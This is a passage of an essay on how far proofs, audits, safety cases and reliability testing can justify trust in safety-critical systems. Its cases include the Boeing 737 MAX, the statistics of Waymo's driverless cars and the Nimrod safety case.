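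MacKenzie's best-known case is VIPER, a microprocessor that a British defence laboratory designed in the 1980s for safety-critical uses. Its promoters said they had proved the design correct. In 1991 Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed the technology, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that this claim was misleading because the proof was incomplete. The company went out of business before the case came to trial, so no judge had to decide what counts as a proof. The question interested MacKenzie because competent people disagreed about it. Some accepted only a chain of small logical steps that a machine could check, while others accepted any argument rigorous enough to convince specialists.

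Proofs about real chips are usually too long to check by hand, so people check them with software and depend on whoever wrote it. Engineers can reduce this dependence a great deal by keeping the part of the software that checks each step very small. But a proof is about a mathematical description of a chip, and someone still has to judge whether the description fits the chip and its surroundings. In a later essay that Downer quotes, MacKenzie wrote that an emphasis on rules and numbers "simply displaces, rather than solves, modernity's problem with trust".

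"Simply" seems too strong. Someone who accepts a machine-checked proof has to trust the checking software, which many other people use and have reason to examine, and the description, which is much shorter than the proof. She no longer has to trust that the proof's author avoided mistakes in thousands of steps. That is an improvement, although it doesn't help if the description leaves out what goes wrong.

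### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners rarely crash, despite the limits of what regulators can check. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) argues that tests and models alone cannot explain this record. Manufacturers have also refined the same basic design for almost 70 years, investigated its failures at great expense and put off attractive innovations until air forces had used them for decades. He calls failures that result from reasonable but mistaken beliefs hidden in tests and models "rational accidents", also the title of his 2024 book.

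In an essay for his publisher, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer adds that no regulator can fully enforce this restraint. Rules can require more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification" of an old one, but they can never perfectly define a light modification. Much depends on whether managers are willing to make expensive choices they cannot justify with numbers.

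The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 as a modification of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The changes included new engines and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. After two crashes, the FAA asked a team drawn from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing originally designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then modified it to counter a tendency for the nose to rise at low speeds. This change made a "relatively benign" system "much more aggressive".

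MCAS could act on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software would push the nose down, and could do so repeatedly. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a failed sensor triggered MCAS in this way on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and the pilots could not counteract the resulting dives. The two crashes killed 346 people.

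Boeing's hazard assessment had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately correct the aircraft's trim, but the crews did not respond that way. During certification, information about MCAS had also been removed from the draft operating manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the system. After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to give crews a procedure, but the second crash happened four months later.

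#### What the regulator knew

The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the MAX to a unit of Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The FAA office overseeing them had 42 staff for 1,500 Boeing representatives, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft. It also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work.

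The US Transportation Department's inspector general later reconstructed what the FAA had learned, and when. Boeing officials mentioned MCAS at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it, according to Insurance Journal (2020). AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reported that Boeing then failed to submit certification documents on changes to the software, including a significant increase in its power to lower the nose. FAA employees involved in flight tests knew about the changes, but the certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told investigators they did not, according to Courthouse News.

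In a separate audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, so an outsider who checked only whether they followed the rules would have found no problem.

The MAX case confirms the sociologists' view that a regulator's approval can rest largely on the word of the company it regulates. But in 2009 Downer had expected the FAA to notice, through its contacts and the gossip it hears, if well-placed engineers had serious doubts about a design. With the MAX, important information did not even reach everyone who needed it inside the FAA. Downer does not treat these crashes as rational accidents, since sensor failure is a foreseeable hazard and he thinks Boeing could have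 avoided the design faults behind them.

#### A failure of requirements validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the finished system meets its safety requirements, from requirements validation, which checks that those requirements would deal with all the hazards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) attribute all failures of modern aircraft to failures of requirements validation. They call the Boeing 737 MAX a typical but "egregious" example because nobody dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor.

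This classification explains why more testing of the same kind might not have helped. Software that acts on one sensor will pass its tests if the requirements allow it to do so. Airliners must also be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, but the assumption that pilots would promptly correct the trim made this fault look less dangerous than it was.

In an assurance case, the weak step would read something like "if the sensor fails, the crew will regain control in time". This claim needs evidence about how ordinary crews respond to several alarms at once, and a reviewer could have attached the defeater *the crew may not recognise what is happening*. Whether this would have saved anyone depends on who the reviewer was. Boeing wrote safety assessments but did not consistently update them as MCAS changed, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the documents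 Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that failures of requirements validation can reflect wider organisational and institutional failure. They identify the gap in the argument, and the sociologists help explain why nobody with the power to stop the aircraft saw it.

The institutional problem has been harder to fix than the software. In a later audit of Boeing's factories, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA still struggled to handle allegations of undue pressure.

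### Audits and what they examine

People who cannot judge a company's technical work can ask an auditor to judge the company. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, describes the consequences of this approach as auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors seldom have the time or expertise to examine all the work, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling it. Organisations respond by creating systems and records that are easy to audit. A clean report reassures outsiders, although it may be unclear what it establishes about the work. Power also pointed out that audits start from suspicion of the people being audited but require trust in the auditors.

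In her Reith Lectures, O'Neill argued that targets and paperwork encourage professionals to satisfy the measure at the expense of the patient or pupil, and that they may spread suspicion. She was also sceptical of transparency, since people can publish a great deal and still mislead. Her alternative was "intelligent accountability", in which independent judges who know the field examine the work in some depth and report on it in terms the public can follow. She wanted people to trust those who deserve it and no one else, so more trust was not necessarily better.

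Both were writing mainly about institutions whose quality is hard to measure. A car company has crash records, so its auditors don't need to rely as much on paperwork. Much therefore depends on what auditors are asked to examine.

#### The audit of Waymo's safety case programme

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, identifying evidence and managing the process. They also checked, through interviews and other means, whether staff applied the policies consistently. Waymo reports that the programme followed all the guidance in a best-practice document from the industry consortium AVSC on assessing safety cases, and satisfied ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

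These checks are worth having because they could expose a company whose staff ignored its procedures or looked for evidence only after deciding to release the software.

But the auditors examined the system for producing safety cases, much as Power would have predicted. Waymo's announcement mentions no tests of the cars, no recalculation of predicted crash rates and no judgement on whether the company's numerical targets are strict enough. If Waymo had set a far too lenient limit on serious collisions, documented its reasons in the approved form and met the limit, an audit of its policies could have found nothing wrong. As with the 737 MAX, the company could have followed the process and still made a bad decision about what counts as safe.

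The audit nevertheless gives the city official who read Waymo's twelve criteria an outside company's word that Waymo follows its own methods. She still does not know the targets, and she now also depends on TÜV SÜD's competence and its independence from Waymo. The announcement includes the auditors' favourable conclusions but no weaknesses they found, so she has little basis for judging how thorough they were.

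### What independence and challenge can do

Assurance engineers argue that good practice reduces how much people must take on trust and makes misplaced trust easier to detect, though they do not claim that an assurance case removes the need for trust. Bloomfield and Rushby describe rules that separate the people who check a system from those who build it, both technically and organisationally, with more separation for more critical systems. They complain that AI companies mostly reduce risk by adjusting the model that creates it, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA encourage manufacturers to set up a safety group that is independent of the designers and able to influence the design.

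The value of an extra assessor depends heavily on how independent she is. Suppose that each assessor would miss a certain kind of serious flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, two assessors will both miss it 4% of the time, and three will all miss it 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that half of each assessor's misses come from an assumption they all share, such as that pilots will react promptly. All of them will then miss the flaw at least 10% of the time:

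| Assessors | All miss the flaw if mistakes are unrelated | All miss it if half of each one's misses come from a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | about 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | about 10% |

A third assessor with the same training adds almost nothing in the last column. Someone who does not share the assumption, such as an airline pilot, would be a better choice. An assessor who is formally independent of the company may still share it.

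Organised challenge is partly a way to find such people. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording defeaters and also writing counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe or that some other conclusion is right. They would make assurance cases available to the people who deploy and use a system, with a short statement from the evaluators because the full case is often very large. Publication opens the case to critics with their own reasons to look for flaws, such as a pilots' union, a rival company or an injured patient's lawyer. Instead of trusting everyone who approved the stroke tool, the patient's son then has to believe only that a competent critic could see the evidence, had a reason to object, and would have been heard. He can look for signs of this, such as an objection that made the hospital delay or withdraw a tool.

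This limits the regress but does not end it, because someone still decides who counts as independent, which evidence to publish and when an objection has been answered. That power can matter even when the debate is open. Campaigners have long called for smoke hoods and backward-facing seats on airliners because, by one common estimate, the impact is survivable in about 80% of US airline accidents. Downer reports that the FAA finds it hard to argue for these measures because it has defined a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. Adding reviewers who used the same definition would not have helped the campaigners.

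Rejecting assurance because it cannot end the regress would be unreasonable, though. Scientists accept most of what they know on other people's word, but that is no reason for them to stop doing experiments. A better test of an assurance arrangement is whether someone would discover misplaced trust before it hurt anybody. Boeing and the FAA failed that test with MCAS, whose flaw became widely known only after an aircraft had crashed. Experience in service provides a check that depends less on any assessor's word, but passengers are at risk while that experience accumulates.

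## How much reliability testing and field data can show

A regulator can rely on evidence in place of trust only if the evidence can show that a system is as reliable as the job requires. The US target for airliners is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a critical system that just meets this target has about a 10% chance of causing such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so crashes would be expected under a much looser target.

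Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can build very reliable systems. US telephone switches, for example, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by running many of them. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone can know that complex software is this reliable before it goes into service.

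### What a failure-free test is worth

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that failures occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that the program will run for another t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). Since λ is unknown, an observer has to average this chance over all the values λ might have.

An observer with no prior opinion might start by treating every value as equally likely. A program with failure rate λ would pass the test with probability e^(−λt₀), so a clean test shifts the observer's belief towards low rates. After the test, her weight on each value of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀), where the t₀ in front makes the weights add up to one. Averaging the survival chance with these weights gives a very simple result:

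P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of running another ten hours without one, a 50% chance of running another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Testers would need to see a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years, before the program had a 50% chance of running another billion without one.

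Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic to treat all failure rates as equally likely, so they also considered observers with an informed opinion. In one of their examples, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but it is tested for only 1,000 hours. The observer who is satisfied after the program passes had already given it a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raised this to 50%, so she had nearly all of her confidence before the test began.

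She might base her opinion on the record of the company's development method. If all n past projects using the method produced an ultra-reliable product, and she started with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, or 92%, which is far too low for flight controls. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure the similarity of two software projects. Having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote helps less than one might hope, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

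### Testing more copies and fixing faults

Testers could save time by running many copies at once. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, calculated how much this would help for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They worked out how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure:

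| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

To estimate reliability well, testers would need to see more than one failure, but Butler and Finelli say that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies of such expensive systems. Developers can now run thousands of copies in simulation, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulation.

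Developers also repair faults as they find them, so a program's latest version should be more reliable than its average record. Littlewood and Strigini use test data from a command and control system to show how slowly these repairs improve reliability. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

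Butler and Finelli extrapolated this kind of trend for an experimental program to the reliability an aircraft needs. On that trend, it would take about 340,000 years just for the last fault that needed fixing to appear. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and only another long run of the program can give high confidence that they haven't.

### The arithmetic for cars

Society tolerates far more failures from drivers than from aircraft, so showing that a car is safe enough takes less testing. According to the research organisation RAND, 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles travelled. RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

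If a car causes deaths at a rate of p per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn). For 95% confidence, a car that is no safer than human drivers should have at most a 5% chance of producing the clean record:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a car with this record is safer than human drivers, although readers often take it to mean the latter.

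Cars that are safer than human drivers can easily fail the test. A car twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Testing can continue after a death, but by the same reasoning the required distance rises to about 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two.

A company has to drive much further to show a small improvement over human drivers than a large one, because a small difference is harder to distinguish from chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to establish a 20% improvement. It also argues that the well-known estimates from RAND, Volvo and the supplier Mobileye all used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

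### What engineers believe before the test

RAND's calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presents a cautious way to include that knowledge. In the usual Bayesian method, an assessor must state how probable she thinks every possible failure rate is. Few people can defend an opinion that detailed, and when a test produces few or no failures, the invented details can determine the result.

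Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less. In their method, which they call conservative Bayesian inference, she states how confident she is that the car meets an engineering goal. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits her statement.

In their example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim to establish is only that the car is at least as safe as they are. When nobody has died in testing, the least favourable assumption has two parts. If the car meets the goal, it only just meets it. If it misses the goal, it is only just worse than a human driver, which makes the fault as hard as possible to detect. With p for the human death rate and g for the goal, n miles without a death then change the odds in the car's favour as follows:

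odds after = odds before × e^((p − g)n)

For 95% confidence the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. If she was 90% confident to begin with, her odds were already 9 to 1, and the driving only has to roughly double them. If she was 10% confident, her odds were 1 to 9, and the driving has to multiply them by 171. Zhao and colleagues give the mileages for these two cases, and the formula supplies the others:

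| Confidence in the goal before testing | Factor by which driving must raise the odds | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 171 | 476 million |
| 50% | 19 | 273 million |
| 90% | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 1 | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the vehicle is safe enough needs almost the same test mileage as RAND calculated, and one who starts out 95% confident needs no road test. A regulator who accepts 69 million miles instead of 275 million is relying on engineering judgement in place of the other 206 million miles.

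The method cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, no matter how far the car drives. The assessor has said only that the car may be 100 times safer than people, so the least favourable assumption is always that it is no safer than that.

By the same formula, a single death would raise the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because Zhao and colleagues allow for the possibility that a car that meets its goal is nearly perfect, in which case a death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it. That seems too harsh if another driver caused the death, but a company that asks for credit for its engineering in advance has little basis for objecting when a death counts against that engineering.

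Being 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, before it has driven on a public road, is a very strong belief, and somebody still has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come partly from guards, which are simple, separately verified components that can bring the car to a safe stop. They also say that nobody yet knows how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability that people want from driverless cars.

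### Waymo's record

RAND's figure seemed out of reach when Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, was presenting Congress with 1.4 million miles of road tests. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. Its percentages imply roughly these counts:

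| Crashes involving | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

Luck cannot explain the gap, even though three serious crashes is a small number. A car that averaged more than nine over this distance would very rarely have as few as three, and even nine would be about 85% below the human figure. The result is also stable. In June, Waymo (2026) had reported 94% fewer serious crashes over 220 million miles.

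The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. The main difficulty is that driverless-car companies had to report even trivial incidents, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' reports and considered whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes might meet that standard.

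Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024. Their rate per mile was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. The judgements are subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against the cars. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, although that result is based on two crashes.

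*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. This helps explain why Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its airbag crashes at intersections are 95% below the human benchmark, but its rear-end airbag crashes are only 41% below.

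### Why good crash data do not establish a death rate

At least three people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, according to the website Humanoid Liability. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot, and the impact threw the rider in front of another vehicle. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

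Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths because, it says, its cars have not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The first two deaths occurred within the 271.3 million miles. A rough calculation using RAND's 2013 national death rate gives about three expected deaths over that distance, so two would be unremarkable.

The national rate is the wrong comparison because it includes freeways and country roads and counts each death once, even if several vehicles were involved. Waymo's two deaths are both counted in its record, although other vehicles were involved in each. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer comparison. In the cities they studied, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in fatal crashes about six times over Waymo's mileage.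 If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would have a 6% chance of being involved in two or fewer.

The evidence on deaths favours Waymo but falls just short of the usual 95% confidence standard. It would be weaker if there were other fatal crashes that the press did not report.

The two deaths are some evidence against assuming that Waymo's cars reduce fatal crashes as much as serious ones. If they had 95% fewer of both, one would expect only 0.3 fatal crashes over this distance, and the chance of two or more would be about 4%. A plausible reason for a difference is that a careful car can avoid causing a crash but can do little about a vehicle that hits it at 95 mph. As the car's own errors become rarer, other people cause a larger share of the remaining crashes, and a different proportion of those may be fatal.

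Waymo tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths, but the reconstructions cannot measure deaths from errors that a human driver would never make.

### Choosing the human benchmark

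The comparison depends as much on the human crash rate as on Waymo's. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues use the average for the wider urban area. The two benchmarks also cover different years. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, since busy streets are more dangerous, but they make a large difference.

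Waymo's crash rate is also higher in its data, because Waymo counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, not only those that a person would have reported to the police. The two differences largely cancel out, so the overall results are similar. Across all cities, Waymo finds 82% fewer injury crashes and Teoh and colleagues find 81% fewer. Because the two methods are quite different, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

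Some differences remain that neither method can remove:

- **Empty cars.** About half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbag crashes, which do not depend on whether anyone is in its car, show a similar reduction.
- **Slow streets.** Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage figures for each speed limit, nobody can adjust for this properly.
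- **Bad drivers and old cars.** The human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old vehicles. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

Insurance claims could help with the last of these. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years over 25 million miles. NAMIC, a trade association for insurers, says they still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before they can set different rates for automated miles, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026).

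Other harms do not appear in crash rates. In October 2025, a routing error took a Waymo onto a San Francisco freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison would exclude this crash because it covers only surface streets, and only crashes in which something touches its car. The human benchmark has the same gap, so both sides are counted the same way, but the comparison would still hide a real danger if driverless cars cause this sort of crash more often than people do. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both built safety products at the ride-hailing company Lyft, add in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger or a bystander even if the car hits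 nothing.

### New software and new roads

Every calculation so far assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo keeps changing its software, and its published figures pool all the versions. Waymo says that splitting the data would leave too few miles for each version, and that researchers have long pooled data in this way to judge technologies such as automatic braking. Pooling is fine for judging how Waymo's cars have affected road safety so far, but passengers today ride with the latest version, whose safety may differ from the pooled average.

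Field data on a single software version can show more about its risk of serious injury than its risk of death, because fatal crashes are rarer. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose one version had driven all of them. If it were only as safe as a human driver, it would have had about ten crashes with serious injuries, so a count of zero or one would be good evidence that it was safer. But it would have had only about one fatal crash, and a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo can therefore check within months whether an update has made serious injuries much more common, but not whether it has doubled the risk of death.

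Companies would like evidence that accumulates faster, and the usual candidate is the count of disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues fitted several statistical models to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's tests. After they corrected the models for past errors, their best estimate was that Waymo's cars had an even chance of going 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. They consider this estimate useful for planning tests but warn against using it to measure safety. Test drivers may come to trust a better car and become slower to take over when they should, and a company that regulators judge by disengagements has a reason to discourage them. The models also cannot show that the latest update has made the car worse until the car fails again.

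New roads and weather raise the same difficulty as new software. The 271.3 million miles include no significant driving in snow, and Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a comparison. Freeway crashes happen at higher speeds, so a good record on city streets is a poor guide to freeway safety. Each time Waymo extends the operating domain, it has few relevant miles, so the decision to expand has to rest mostly on engineering evidence.

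### What would settle the question for cars

Waymo is close to having enough data to answer one narrow question, whether its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than average drivers on city streets. After three fatal crashes, including the one in Dallas, the cars would need about 350 million miles to meet the 95% standard against the figures Teoh and colleagues collected. At their spring 2026 pace, they could reach that distance by the end of the year, provided there have been no more deaths.

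Stronger claims need far more driving. If Waymo's cars continue to have fatal crashes at about a third of the human rate, it would take more than 2 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that their true rate is less than half the human one. A growing fleet could drive that far in several years. Freeways would need a separate count. Someone would also have to estimate how often sober and attentive drivers crash, which is difficult because nobody records how many miles they drive.

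According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require companies to report mileage by month and place, with human-supervised driving listed separately. Reporting these figures would cost little compared with the driving itself, and without them the public has to rely on each company's own claims about its safety.

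Even with better data, people would still have to judge how safe is safe enough. Teoh and colleagues say that crashing less than human drivers do does not by itself make a car safe, and Waymo likewise leaves that judgement to its safety case.

### Why emergency systems and airliners differ

Cars are neither the easiest nor the hardest systems to test. Some systems are much easier because they seldom have to act. A reactor's emergency shutdown system may wait years between real demands, but testers can simulate one demand after another. By RAND's formula, about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure give 95% confidence that the system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. At one a minute, that takes about three weeks. The simulated emergencies must resemble real ones, which is a demanding requirement, but the amount of testing is manageable.

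Butler and Finelli show that the testing time needed to demonstrate a given reliability depends heavily on how often a system receives inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, showing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours would take 1.1 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, as flight controls do, and 1.3 years for one that handles a single input a day. They caution that each test usually takes longer for slower systems, so these times are optimistic.

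The design of a plant can also reduce the reliability its software needs. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs greater reliability must also have separate safety mechanisms, so nobody has to justify an implausibly low failure rate for a single program.

The hospital's stroke tool is even easier to test. If it caught all 59 strokes in a representative set of scans, the hospital could be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of strokes. A tool that misses some strokes needs a larger trial, but one that a hospital can still afford. It is harder to find out what radiologists do when they work with the tool, as the mammography software showed.

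Airliners are at the other extreme, with a target some 500 times stricter than the human rate of involvement in fatal crashes on city streets, which is about one in 1.8 million hours at 25 miles an hour. Showing with 95% confidence that an aircraft type meets the target would take 3 billion hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly only about 100 million hours in 30 years, so the type would retire long before it had flown enough hours to confirm that it met the target.

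The guidelines for airborne software acknowledged this and set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave results that deserved enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini object that certifiers then demand a very low probability of failure but accept evidence that cannot establish it. The excellent record of airliner software since then suggests that the engineers were right to judge their software reliable. But they had to make that judgment before the record existed, so most of their confidence had to come from how they had designed and checked the software.

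## Whether a written safety argument adds justified confidence

The engineers who wrote airliner software had reasons to think it reliable before it flew, but the guidelines did not require them to set those reasons out, whereas an assurance case does. Writing out an argument can justify more confidence only by making better use of existing facts, since it produces no new ones about the aircraft. It may reveal that nobody has tested something important, or explain to an assessor why a test result matters. It may also do neither and only make a favourable conclusion easier to believe, as happened with a case that Britain's Ministry of Defence paid for in the early 2000s.

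### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during the refuelling, run back along the fuselage and seeped into a bay containing a very hot air duct. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. On this account, no part failed. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military air regulator's manual on safety cases, the valve and duct worked as designed, and the crew flew the aircraft correctly.

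Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the Nimrod's, a Ministry of Defence project team finished it, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The regulator's manual lists errors in it that bear directly on the fire:

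| In the safety case | In reality |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot-air duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews used it routinely throughout flights |
| Insulation keeps the outside of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

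People who flew or serviced Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors. But nobody at the aircraft's base helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

The paperwork did contain a warning, because BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, number H73. In the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately hid the scale of these gaps from its customer at handover meetings in 2004. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully and later classed H73 as "tolerable".

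Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but part of it came from easier conditions, when the aircraft were newer and the RAF used them much less heavily than it did from the late 1990s.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. This counterfactual judgement is plausible, since H73 was already on the list. He also thought that bad safety cases do harm. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that such cases had "lulled people into a sense of false security". For example, the imaginary fire suppression system gave anyone who looked at the fire hazard a reason to stop worrying about it.

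Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep the method, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own cases with the people who operate and maintain the equipment, keep them short, and call them "risk cases" as a reminder not to assume safety. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to a statement he made that December. The new name did not last, and the ministry's current guidance, *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), refers to safety cases.

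### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (which others date to 2011) that setting out to show that a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is and neglect other evidence. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. It can spread to the regulator, who reads the argument in the order its writers chose and may come to see the system as they do.

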